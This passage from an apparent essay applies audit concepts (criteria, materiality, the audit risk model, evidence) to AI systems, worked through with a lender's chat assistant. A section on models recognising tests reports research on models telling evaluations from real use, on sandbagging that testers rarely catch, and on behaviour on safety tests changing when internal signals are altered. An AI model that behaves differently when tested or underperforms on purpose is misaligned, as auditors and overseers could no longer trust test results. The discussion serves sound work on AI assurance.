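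This is a good argument for looking beyond the numbers, but the added criteria make the meaning of a fail less clear. A company could meet every requirement the law spells out and still fail the audit because nobody there was accountable for bias. They also require more judgement. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a company disclosed a ratio, but may well disagree on whether it gave a risk "appropriate evaluation".

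The criteria also have the same limits as the law. New York requires companies to disclose impact ratios but not to reduce bias, and none of the fourteen criteria sets a minimum ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could therefore pass if the company had calculated and disclosed the ratio properly. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the law's focus restricts what their criteria can achieve.

### Other sources of criteria

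Several other documents could supply criteria for an AI engagement, but they support quite different conclusions.

| Source | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company runs a management system for AI that meets the standard |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The company carried out the risk work it says it did, within limits it set itself |
| European harmonised standard | A high-risk system meets the requirements of the standard, and so probably the parts of the EU AI Act it covers |
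| Developer's own safety policy | The developer did what a particular version of its policy promised |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of coming from a recognised international body. KPMG (2025), announcing its own certificate, says the standard requires "a robust system of controls". Under the standard, a company assesses its AI risks, selects controls and explains which of the listed controls it has left out. For the lender's assistant, an auditor could check that the provider had set an accuracy target, measured against it and acted on the results. The standard sets no maximum rate of wrong answers, so the 1% limit would have to come from elsewhere.

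The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary framework in 2023. It groups risk work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "measure" is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An auditor can look for the document, but NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The framework is therefore more useful as a source of topics than of pass marks. The company would have to turn those topics into specific commitments before an engagement could begin.

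Harmonised standards could eventually provide more precise criteria. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but that word would fail the reliability test on its own. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to turn such requirements into technical detail. They missed their original deadline of April 2025 and released a first draft, on quality management, for comment that October. A system that follows a finished standard gets a legal presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A draft can still serve as criteria, but meeting it brings no such presumption. An auditor planning an engagement in late 2026 therefore has to check the status of each standard.

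A developer's safety policy is often the most specific source of criteria for a powerful general-purpose model. In it, the developer might promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold. An auditor could check whether the developer ran the tests before release and applied the threshold, but the conclusion would not cover whether the threshold was low enough. The report should give the policy's date, because the developer could otherwise quietly relax a promise it was about to break.

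Private standards are another possible source of criteria. CFO Dive notes that the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents comes from a company, so an auditor would need to check how AIUC wrote it before presuming it suitable. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli called the firm's own AIUC-1 certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it does not eliminate risk.

### When the company picks its own criteria

In a company audit, management prepares the accounts under accounting rules that someone else wrote. Accountants also have outside criteria for some reports on technology vendors, notably the AICPA's trust services criteria for SOC 2. Much AI work has no such outside criteria yet. Under the joint AICPA and CPA Canada paper, as Accounting Today describes it, either the responsible party or the engaging party may select the criteria, and the engaging party is responsible for determining that they suit its purposes.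 A provider that hires its own auditor fills both roles, so it could select the criteria and then approve them itself.

ISAE 3000 also allows purpose-made criteria, unless they would produce a misleading report. Ideally, the intended users or the engaging party acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. Without that acknowledgement, the auditor may have to do more to assess the criteria. The auditor must also warn readers in the report that the information may not suit other purposes.

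Supporters of letting the provider and lender write the criteria can fairly argue that the alternative is often no assurance. No public body has defined what counts as a wrong answer from a lender's chat assistant, and the provider and lender probably know more about the subject than a standards committee would. Readers can also see the definition, even if they disagree with it.

Critics object that when a company writes its own test, passing shows only that it meets its own standards. The problem has also come up in the EU, where auditors of large platforms have used the platforms' own definitions of terms in the law. Lam and colleagues try to prevent it by requiring standardised, public criteria from an outside framework, though they recognise that companies may capture the bodies that write the standards. They also warn that little stops AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass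 in order to win clients.

Firms that sell testing or assurance already help to write criteria. *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (VDE, 2025) announces a voluntary German standard for low-risk AI, which the technology association VDE developed with PwC Germany, the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab and others. In *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), the certifier TÜV Saarland publishes its own test requirements, modelled on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Such firms have useful experience, and publishing the requirements at least lets outsiders compare them with a competitor's.

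How much it helps to disclose the definition of an error depends on the reader. Suppose the provider counts only false statements as errors, so its error rate is 0.7% and the auditor gives a clean opinion. A risk specialist at the lender may notice that the definition excludes omissions, but cannot tell from it that including them would raise the rate to 1.6%, a difference of about 9,000 bad answers a quarter. The lender would be better protected if it agreed the definition with the provider before anyone marked an answer, and asked for a separate figure for omissions.

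## Materiality: how large an error has to be to matter

Once the lender and the provider agree on what counts as a wrong answer, they have to decide how many wrong answers matter. In company accounts, materiality is an amount of money, so auditors can add up different kinds of mistakes and compare the total with a single limit.

### Materiality in a company audit

Under *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), the UK audit regulator's version of the international standard on materiality, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions that readers base on the accounts. The auditor usually starts with a percentage of some figure that readers watch. The regulator, the FRC, gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. A manufacturer that earns £10 million before tax would therefore have a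 materiality of £500,000. The auditor uses judgement to choose both the percentage and the starting figure. If the sale of a factory had doubled this year's profit, the auditor might use a normal year's profit instead.

An auditor who looked only for errors of £500,000 or more could miss three errors of £200,000 each that all inflate profit and total £600,000. Auditors therefore set a lower figure, called performance materiality, and design their tests around it. For the manufacturer it might be £350,000, which leaves a margin of £150,000 for errors that nobody finds or corrects. Each of the three errors is also below £350,000, so the auditor keeps a list of uncorrected errors and compares their total with the £500,000.

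Some items, such as directors' pay or a drug company's research costs, need a lower limit of their own because readers care about small errors in them. An error can also matter because of its nature, whatever its size. Staff guidance from the US securities regulator, the SEC (1999), offers no "safe harbor" for errors below 5% of earnings, according to a law firm's summary, FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, masks a change in a trend or hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. Suppose analysts expected the manufacturer to earn at least £10 million, and it reports £10.02 million, including a £50,000 overstatement. The error is a tenth of materiality, but without it the company would have missed the forecast.

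Auditors can't reliably search for errors that matter only because of their nature rather than their size. The FRC concedes that it is not practicable to design tests that would detect all of them, so auditors have to recognise such errors when they come across them.

### Materiality for other subjects

ISAE 3000 keeps most of this method but replaces "economic" decisions with "relevant" ones. Under the text reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), auditors weigh an error's size alongside factors such as how many people the subject affects, whether the error involves a breach of the law and whether it was deliberate. When they add up the uncorrected errors, they may leave out only those that are clearly trivial.

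Even trivial errors can be informative when there are many of them. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* points out that many tiny errors in one area may mean that a measuring instrument needs recalibrating. If the lender's assistant misquoted a fee by a penny in 3,000 answers, no customer would care, but the auditor would want to know what else the faulty calculation had affected.

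Adding up errors works well if they share a unit. In an example from the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers sustainability reports, a company reports the waste from four sites, and materiality is 5,000 units. The auditor finds errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three of the sites and none at the fourth. No single error reaches 5,000 units, but the total is 5,579, so the waste figure is materially wrong.

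The lender's auditor could face the same problem. Suppose the auditor tests answers about fees, early repayment and cancellation separately and estimates that 4,000 are wrong in each group. Each estimate is well below the 10,000 wrong answers that the provider's claim allows, but together they total 12,000. If the auditor instead drew one random sample from all one million answers, there would be no separate results to add up, and the IAASB guide would allow the working limit to be the same as the full limit.

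The provider's claim complicates matters because it already contains a limit. Strictly, materiality applies to the gap between the rate the provider reports and the real one. If the provider reports 0.6% and the real rate is 0.8%, the lender would probably do nothing differently. If it reports 0.9% and the real rate is 1.1%, the gap is the same size, but the lender might end the contract. The IAASB gives a similar example, in which a chief executive earns a bonus if customer satisfaction reaches 75%. The company reports 77%, but the real figure is 74%. That error is probably material, but it might not be if the target were 90%, because the company would have missed it either way.

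### No common unit for AI errors

Auditors can add up errors in a set of accounts because they can measure each one in money. For example, £200,000 of overvalued stock and £200,000 of missing costs have the same effect on profit. An AI system's errors can be too different to add up in this way. Suppose a general-purpose assistant quotes the wrong late fee 9,000 times, refuses to help 40 people with a loan application because their names sound foreign, and gives one person working instructions for making a poisonous gas. The total of 9,041 errors is not a useful measure of how serious they are.

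One could give each type of error a weight. If a wrong fee scores 1 point, a biased refusal 10 and a dangerous instruction 1,000, the assistant scores 10,400. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, it scores 23,000. If the limit were 20,000, the assistant would pass with the first weights and fail with the second, although its behaviour was the same. Companies do something similar when they convert greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, using factors from research on how much each gas warms the planet. But there are no accepted factors for converting wrong fees into biased refusals.

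If a company measures each error by what it costs to put right, it mostly measures its own losses. A biased refusal by the assistant may cost the company nothing, because a person who never learns that they were treated differently will not ask for compensation.

Accountants had this problem before AI. The IAASB notes that there may be no reasonable basis for adding errors about hazardous waste to errors about ordinary waste, even though both can be measured in tonnes, because readers tolerate far less error about hazardous waste. In 2019 the AICPA published a discussion paper on judging materiality for subjects that cannot be measured in numbers. The Journal of Accountancy's *Determining materiality for nonquantitative subjects* (2019) described this as an even more daunting version of an already difficult exercise. The AICPA published the final version as *Materiality considerations for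 attestation engagements* (2020).

### Four substitutes

Without a common unit, people who write claims and policies for AI use several narrower measures.

| Measure | Who usually sets it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate limit, such as 1% | The provider, or the provider and customer in a contract | What the system can achieve and what the customer will accept |
| Ratio between groups, such as 0.8 | A regulator, or a company that borrows a regulator's figure | A rule of thumb for spotting discrimination |
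| Severity classes with separate limits | The provider and customer, sometimes with a regulator's guidance | How much harm one error can do |
| Capability threshold | The developer, in its own safety policy | The developer's view of when misuse would become much more dangerous |

An error-rate limit is easy to understand, but the right figure depends heavily on how the AI is used. EY's Richard Jackson told the Journal of Accountancy that people have "very different tolerances" for an AI that books a vacation and one that performs heart surgery. In the same article, Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before the work begins. The vendor considers its own risks at this stage, and this later helps determine the criteria, so the vendor has considerable influence over what will count as a serious failure. EU law defines a materiality threshold for audits of large online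 platforms, but a lender and its chat-assistant provider have to work out their own.

A ratio between groups can reveal unequal treatment that an average hides, but it doesn't show whether the treatment is good. An assistant that gave every group wrong answers 10% of the time would still have a perfect ratio of 1.

A capability threshold is set on what a model can do, rather than on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a developer's policy sets the threshold at 50% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. An auditor would care a great deal if the developer reported 48% and the real score was 52%, but much less if it reported 20% and the real score was 24%. As with the chief executive's bonus target, a small error matters more when the figure is close to the threshold, but here far more people could be harmed if the figure is wrong.

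Severity classes most resemble what financial auditors already do when they set a lower limit for directors' pay. Sustainability auditors are moving in the same direction. A case study from the accountancy body ACCA groups the contents of a sustainability report partly by how much error readers will tolerate in each. According to the accounting firm BDO's *New IAASB guidance clarifies the application of materiality under ISSA 5000*, a summary of guidance from 2026, auditors of these reports often need different thresholds for different topics.

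The manufacturer's auditor chooses the £500,000 limit, but an auditor of an AI system often finds the limit already set in the provider's claim or the developer's policy. The auditor can object that it does not suit the readers' needs, but that is harder than choosing a suitable limit.

### Two limits for the lender

Suppose the assistant tells a customer who is short of money that they can skip the next two payments without consequences. The customer skips both, and the lender declares them in default. Under a single 1% limit, this answer counts the same as one that gets a late fee wrong by £2. The provider's claim would still be true if all 10,000 permitted wrong answers told customers they could safely skip payments when they couldn't.

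The lender and provider could agree on two limits instead. Ordinary wrong answers may make up at most 1% of all answers, or 10,000 a quarter. Severe ones, which lead a customer to default, may make up at most 1 in 100,000, or ten a quarter. If the auditor found 8,000 ordinary wrong answers and 15 severe ones, the assistant would fail because it exceeded the limit on severe errors, even though its overall error rate of about 0.8% would be within the original claim.

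The parties would need to define "severe" by the answer's content, because an auditor reading a transcript cannot tell whether the customer later defaulted or whether the answer was the reason. A workable definition might be any answer that describes a due payment as optional. This leaves borderline cases, such as "paying a few days late should be fine". If eight of the 15 severe answers were like this and the marking guide treated them as ordinary, only seven severe answers would remain and the assistant would pass. A provider therefore has as much reason to argue for a narrow definition of "severe" as for a high limit.

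Separate limits also involve weights. A limit of ten for severe answers and 10,000 for ordinary ones implies that a severe answer is about 1,000 times worse. That ratio may be too high or too low, and neither party is likely to have evidence for the exact figure. The advantage of separate limits is that a good record on fees can't make up for a bad one on defaults, as it could in a points system.

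At the ordinary limit of 1%, if each customer asks one question, 10,000 people a quarter, or 40,000 a year, get a wrong answer about their money. A human adviser who answered 50 questions a day with the same error rate would mislead someone every other day on average. Whether the lender should accept this rate depends partly on what it would use instead, since its call-centre staff also make mistakes.

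An average can also hide a group of customers who get much worse service. Suppose 950,000 of the answers are in English, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 50,000 are in Polish, with an error rate of 9%. That makes 4,750 wrong answers in English and 4,500 in Polish. The overall rate is 0.925%, so the assistant passes, even though Polish speakers are 18 times as likely to get a wrong answer.

A ratio between groups might not expose this either. The assistant answers correctly 99.5% of the time in English and 91% of the time in Polish, so the ratio is 0.91, well above the usual minimum of 0.8. The ratio looks alarming only if the auditor compares error rates instead of success rates. Applying the 1% limit to each language would be simpler, and would allow 500 wrong answers in Polish instead of 4,500.

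The severe limit is harder to divide up this way. One in 100,000 works out at half an answer for the Polish speakers, so a single severe answer would exceed the limit. The parties could count over a full year, which would allow two, or accept that the limit for a small group is effectively zero. They would also have to pay for the much larger samples needed to test such a low limit.

### Whose decisions count

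Suppose the lender makes £100 million a year before tax. Materiality for its accounts, at 5% of that, would be £5 million. Refunding £25 to each of the 10,000 customers who got a wrong answer in a quarter would cost £250,000. If ten people defaulted, at a loss to the lender of £3,000 each, that would add £30,000. The auditor of its accounts could reasonably ignore both sums, even though a default might mean years of trouble getting credit for each of the ten people.

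Company auditors look at errors from the investor's side because, according to an older accounting framework cited by the FRC, investors provide the risk capital, so accounts that meet their needs will also meet most of the needs of other readers that accounts can satisfy. This is fairly plausible for accounts, since a supplier and a shareholder both want to know whether the company can pay its bills. It is much less plausible for a chat assistant, because the lender wants to know whether the assistant is cheaper than a call centre without causing too many complaints, while the customer wants the right answer to one question.

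ISAE 3000 allows the intended users to be people other than investors, but they usually do not include the lender's customers. Auditors also do not ordinarily consider how errors affect particular users with unusual needs, unless the parties designed the engagement for them. If the lender would keep the assistant despite 15 severe answers, an auditor who followed the definition strictly might conclude that the difference between 10 and 15 is immaterial.

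The lender's decisions can reflect its customers' interests, because unhappy customers complain, sue or leave, but only if the harm to customers eventually hurts the lender. The IAASB uses similar reasoning in its example of a company that has contaminated a small community's water. The harm may be material although it affects few people, because a lawsuit could seriously damage the company and its other stakeholders. But a customer who never discovers that an answer about early repayment was wrong will pay more than they needed to, and won't complain, sue or leave because of it.

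The reply is stronger if the intended users include a regulator, whose decisions are supposed to protect customers. Lam and colleagues go further and count the communities an algorithm affects as stakeholders in an audit, alongside regulators and readers of the report. Published results could help these groups act, but a customer with a question about a late fee is unlikely to look for an audit report before asking it.

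### Double materiality

Sustainability reporting can consider the people affected more directly. Under "double materiality", a company considers both how sustainability matters affect its finances and how its activities affect society and the environment. European reporting standards require this, but BDO says Australia's do not.

The IAASB guide shows how an auditor would apply materiality to safety incidents at a large workplace. Local rules provide for an investigation or closure only after ten reported incidents, which is when investors and lenders would start to worry about the financial effects. Most of the workers come from the neighbouring community, where people say that two incidents would affect whether they take jobs there or go on strike. The auditor uses the lower figure, two, as the materiality threshold.

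The same approach could improve the lender's engagement. The lender might act only after 50 severe answers, because it expects the regulator to step in at that point, while a group representing borrowers says more than ten is unacceptable. The auditor would then use ten, which would give customers some influence over the limit without having to read the report.

This addresses whose limit to use but does not supply the missing unit. The auditor in the IAASB example chooses between two limits on the same count of incidents. The method gives no way to compare 9,000 wrong fees with 40 biased refusals.

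One practical obstacle is that auditors must consider both sides only if the reporting framework or the company's own criteria require it, so a provider that writes its own criteria can leave this out. Another is choosing whom to consult. The IAASB suggests asking whether a company picked only stakeholders who are interested in its positive effects. A provider could make a similar mistake unintentionally by consulting only English-speaking borrowers. For a general-purpose model, the people at risk may not be customers at all. They may be the neighbours of a person who asks how to make a poisonous gas, and nobody can identify them in advance.

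The method also still depends on people's decisions. The workers in the example could refuse a job or strike, so their limit has a clear meaning. A borrower who trusts a wrong answer has no comparable choice, because they don't know it is wrong.

The IAASB comes closer to counting the harm itself when it discusses deaths in a mine. It advises against applying a percentage to the number of deaths, because readers would probably consider even one material. The lender could treat severe answers similarly by requiring the provider to disclose every one it knows of, even if there are fewer than ten. The auditor would then check whether the list was complete, and readers could decide whether seven was too many.

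## The audit risk model: inherent, control and detection risk

A limit of 1% on wrong answers does not tell the auditor how many answers to check. Any sample can miss a breach of the limit, so the auditor has to decide what chance of missing one is acceptable and plan enough work to stay within it. Financial auditors do this with a formula known as the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

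Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a favourable opinion on a claim that is materially wrong. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would let such an error through, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. An error reaches the readers of the report only if all three happen, so the audit risk model multiplies the three chances.

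Inherent and control risk would exist even if nobody audited the company, as IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the basic standard for company audits, explains. The auditor can assess these two risks but can only change detection risk, by running more tests or better ones. An auditor therefore usually works backwards:

detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose the auditor of the lender's assistant will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that the provider's claim would be materially wrong without any controls, and a 50% chance that the controls would fail to correct it. The acceptable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the auditor has no grounds for relying on either figure, both rise to 100% and the acceptable detection risk falls to 5%, so all the assurance has to come from the auditor's tests.

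The 5% is a convention. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator (PCAOB), uses it only as an illustration. But Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, wrote that the same figure in an earlier American standard seemed to have become a standard itself.

### How auditors rate the risks

Auditors rate inherent risk based on the company and the item they are testing. Complex calculations and uncertain estimates, for example, tend to get a higher rating than simple records. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) requires auditors to test the controls if they want to rate control risk below the maximum. Even good controls leave some control risk, because staff make mistakes and managers can override the rules.

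Some auditors use percentages for these ratings and others use words. IFAC allows both and regards the ratings as judgements that can't be precise measurements. Its text also lets auditors give inherent and control risk a single combined rating, but the UK's FRC now requires a separate rating for each.

The sampling standard splits detection risk into two factors: the chance that comparisons and other general tests miss the error, and the chance that detailed tests of a sample miss it. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50% and the general tests have a 30% chance of missing a material error, the detailed tests can have at most a 33% chance of missing it. Without the general tests, that limit falls to 10%. For the lender's auditor, comparing error rates with complaints would be too crude a general test to justify a figure as low as 30%.

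### Rating an AI system

The inherent risk of an AI system depends largely on its task, its users and how much it can do without a person's approval. Quoting a late fee from a table is easier for the lender's assistant than working out the cost of repaying a loan early. Customers who leave out important details or try to trick the assistant make errors more likely. If the assistant could also move payment dates, a misunderstanding might lead to a missed payment before anyone at the lender read the conversation, so more of its errors would be severe.

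Control risk depends on measures such as filters, human review and monitoring. A filter might block any answer that quotes a fee missing from the lender's table. Staff might approve answers about skipped payments before customers see them, and monitoring might alert the provider to a rise in errors early enough to correct its 1% statement.

The auditor has to check which outputs each control covers. The fictional credit-scoring system in the Compact article approves or rejects some applications automatically and sends the rest to staff. Human review is a control only over the applications sent to staff, so an auditor who counted it as a control over automatic rejections would rate control risk too low.

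Control risk is also easy to confuse with a filter's success rate. Suppose a filter blocks half of all wrong answers. If 3% of the assistant's answers are wrong before filtering, about 1.5% of those that reach customers are still wrong, so the claim that at most 1% are wrong is still false. If 1.8% are wrong before filtering, about 0.9% are wrong afterwards and the claim is true. The filter blocks the same share of wrong answers in both cases, but makes the claim true only in the second. A control risk of 50% means that a claim that would be materially wrong without the controls has about a 50% chance of still being materially wrong with them.

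Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests miss failures. The auditor's questions might be simpler than those customers ask, or the markers might not know consumer-credit law well enough to spot a wrong answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which has one error rate for false alarms and another for missed faults, and detection risk corresponds to the second.

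They argue that auditors need at least "black-box" access, which lets auditors put questions to a system and see its answers but not how it works inside. They acknowledge that such access cannot show whether the developer follows good practice. An auditor with no other access would therefore have little basis for rating control risk below 100%.

The method is not only theoretical for AI, since EU law requires auditors of large online platforms to analyse all three risks.

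### Objections to the formula

Critics have long objected that the formula treats the risks as independent when they are not. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) describes two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The riskier firm produces more errors for its controls to catch, so its control risk should be higher too. An auditor who looked only at the design of the controls would rate control risk the same at both firms.

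AI systems can have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers because its fee table is out of date, and the filter checks those answers against the same table. The filter will pass nearly all of them. Control risk is then close to 100% instead of 50%. With detection risk still at 12.5%, audit risk is about 10%, twice what the auditor intended. A filter built on the same language model as the assistant could likewise share its mistakes.

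Some evidence suggests that experienced auditors allow for the link between inherent and control risk. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to rate both risks in eight cases. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the auditors did not treat the two risks as independent. The study doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount, and auditors of AI systems have far fewer past engagements to learn from.

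Another objection concerns what the 5% means. It is tempting to read it as the chance that a clean opinion is wrong, but that chance is higher. Imagine 1,000 engagements like the lender's, with an inherent risk of 80%, a control risk of 50% and a detection risk of 12.5%:

- In 800, the claim would be materially wrong without controls.
- The providers' controls put 400 of those right.
- The auditors find the error in 350 of the remaining 400 and miss it in 50.

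The 50 missed errors are 5% of all 1,000 engagements. But the auditors give clean opinions in only 650: the 50 where they missed a material error, the 400 where the controls corrected one, and the 200 where there was never one. About 7.7% of the clean opinions are therefore wrong.

Leslie made a similar calculation but counted only engagements in which neither the company nor the auditor found an error. That leaves 250 of the 1,000, and 50 of those, or 20%, are wrong. His formula is:

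remaining risk = product of the risks ÷ (product of the risks + 1 − inherent risk)

In one of his examples, the product is 2.25% but the remaining risk is 8.26%. If inherent risk really is 100%, the remaining risk is also 100%, because an auditor who knows that a material error exists should not believe a test that fails to find it. But auditors who enter 100% usually mean that they don't know the inherent risk and want to be cautious.

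The ratings are also easy to adjust. If the lender's auditor lowered inherent risk from 80% to 40%, the acceptable detection risk would double from 12.5% to 25%, and the auditor could do much less testing. When the AICPA added inherent risk to its version of the formula, some members of its task force worried that competitive pressure would lead auditors to lower their ratings this way. An auditor of AI systems who competes on price has the same temptation, and there is less of a track record to show that a rating is too low.

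The PCAOB says that the formula does not include every factor and that some auditors find it useful for planning. That seems fair. The results are only as accurate as the guesses that go into the formula, but it does show which guess matters most.

### When a larger sample cannot help

Sampling risk, one of the two sources of detection risk, is the chance that the auditor's sample gives a different result than testing every item would. A larger sample makes this less likely.

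Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian version of the international standard, gives unsuitable tests and misread evidence as examples. The PCAOB describes an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's records. Even contacting every customer in those records would not reveal a debt that the company had left out of them.

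In the text that applies until 15 December 2026, the PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, and its version of the formula assumes that this risk is negligible. That assumption is plausible for invoices, because auditors know what a correct one looks like. It is much less plausible when an auditor questions an AI system under artificial conditions and has to assume that the system would behave the same way with customers.

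Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests do not represent the assistant's real behaviour. Suppose also that, if they don't, the auditor will miss a material error however many questions they ask. In the other 90% of cases, the auditor will miss it only through an unlucky sample. The total is then:

detection risk = 0.10 + 0.90 × sampling risk

With an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%, the acceptable detection risk was 12.5%. Unrepresentative tests account for 10 percentage points of that, so sampling risk must be no more than 0.025 ÷ 0.90, or about 2.8%. The auditor can still achieve this with a much larger sample.

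If inherent and control risk are both 100%, the acceptable detection risk is only 5%. No sample is large enough to achieve this, because sampling cannot reduce detection risk below 10%. Even after a million test questions, audit risk would still be 10%.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure:

| Chance that the tests do not represent real behaviour | Highest sampling risk if inherent risk is 80% and control risk 50% | Highest sampling risk if both are 100% |
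|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 10.7% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 7.9% | No sample is large enough |
| 10% | 2.8% | No sample is large enough |
| 15% | No sample is large enough | No sample is large enough |

Unrepresentative tests may sometimes still reveal the error. If they did so half the time, a 10% chance of unrepresentative tests would create a minimum detection risk of 5% instead of 10%. But 5% would still be all the detection risk allowed to an auditor who could rely on neither the inherent risk rating nor the controls.

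The lender's auditor can avoid much of this problem by marking transcripts from the quarter, because the assistant gave those answers to real customers. Missing transcripts and careless marking would still create some non-sampling risk. No such record exists for a version the provider has not yet released, or for a developer's claim that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon, so auditors have to rely on artificial tests in those cases.

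### Models that recognise tests

Artificial tests may be unrepresentative partly because language models can often tell them from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and chose the questions that worked best for that model.

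The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means roughly that, given one random test transcript and one random real transcript, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

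The results depend partly on the choice of transcripts. All the models tended to rate real conversations with Claude models as less test-like than those with other companies' models, and Li and colleagues could correct for only part of this. Their benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

Li and colleagues summarise other research relevant to those questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that in up to a third of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without writing it down. Several groups also found that altering the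 internal signals that models use to represent being tested changed the models' behaviour on safety tests.

Deliberate underperformance can also be hard to spot. In a blinded exercise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers correctly classified only one of five models as underperforming or normal, and two of five after they got more access. Five models are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

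An auditor cannot put any of these numbers straight into the formula, because none of the studies measured the chance that a model both recognises the test and behaves differently enough to hide a material error. The 10% in the lender's example is therefore a guess. But for at least some kinds of claim, the studies make it hard to defend the usual assumption that non-sampling risk is negligible.

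For ordinary questions about late fees, the risk is probably small. A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully, but it still has the same out-of-date fee table. The risk is more serious when the test is meant to show what a model would refuse to do, or whether its abilities have reached a dangerous level, because the model could pass by behaving differently during the test.

### The comparison with fraud

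Financial auditors also have to deal with people who adapt to their tests. A manager who invents sales can forge the invoices and persuade a friendly customer to confirm them. IFAC accepts that an auditor's tests may fail to reveal a carefully organised fraud. Auditors are not expected to be experts in spotting forgeries, and they have no legal power to search for hidden documents. Checking more documents may not help, because the extra ones may be forged just as well.

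Fraud therefore keeps detection risk above some minimum, much as test recognition does, yet auditors still give opinions on company accounts and investors still find those opinions useful. This is a strong argument against giving up on AI assurance just because models can recognise tests. Auditors could treat test recognition as they treat fraud, as a limitation that they reduce where they can and explain to readers.

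The comparison with fraud has limits, though. A fraud usually leaves traces outside the company, such as a sale with no matching payment at the bank, and the people involved may confess or fear prison. At least one person at the company also knows the truth, whereas a provider whose model behaves differently in tests may be as misled as the auditor. The provider could then honestly sign a letter saying it had disclosed everything it knew, and the letter would not help the auditor.

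In other ways, a model is easier to investigate than a dishonest finance director. An auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times, change one detail at a time and, with enough access, examine its internal workings. The people who run the company may still deceive the auditor, for example by training their assistant on the test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels for leading AI developers. Only the highest, which is not yet feasible, would rule out material deception by the company.

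Test recognition also makes control risk and detection risk depend on each other. Suppose the provider's main control is to test each new version before release, with questions much like the auditor's. If the assistant behaves differently in tests, it will probably pass both sets. With an inherent risk of 80% and a 10% chance that neither set represents real behaviour, audit risk is at least 0.8 × 0.10, or 8%. That is above 5% even before allowing for sampling risk, so no sample would be large enough, even though the provider has controls. The auditor would do better to look for controls that work on real conversations, such as staff regularly checking the answers given to customers.

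## Sufficient appropriate evidence about an AI system

Before signing a report, an auditor needs "sufficient appropriate evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on its relevance to the claim and its reliability. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of material error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text of ISAE 3000 warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

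Suppose the lender's assistant gives 80% of its answers on weekdays, when 0.8% are wrong, and 20% at weekends, when 2.4% are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.12%, so the provider's claim of at most 1% is false. If the provider hands over only weekday transcripts, an auditor who marks 500 of them will probably get a figure near 0.8%. Marking 50,000 would bring the figure very close to 0.8% and make the auditor more confident in it, even though the rate for the whole quarter is 1.12%.

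Several pieces of evidence may also share one weakness. If the provider's chief engineer, compliance officer and sales director all give the error rate as 0.7%, but all read it off the same dashboard, the auditor has learned only what the dashboard shows. Consistent evidence is usually more convincing if it comes from different sources or is of different kinds.

### Ranking evidence by its source

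As a rule, evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get second-hand, and evidence from outsiders is more reliable than evidence from the audited company. The company's own evidence is more reliable if staff produced it under good controls. ISAE 3000 allows for important exceptions, such as evidence from an outsider who knows little about the subject or has an interest in the result.

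With AI, the most reliable source often doesn't supply the most relevant evidence. The auditor's own test questions are a more reliable source than the provider's transcripts, but the transcripts contain the answers that the claim covers.

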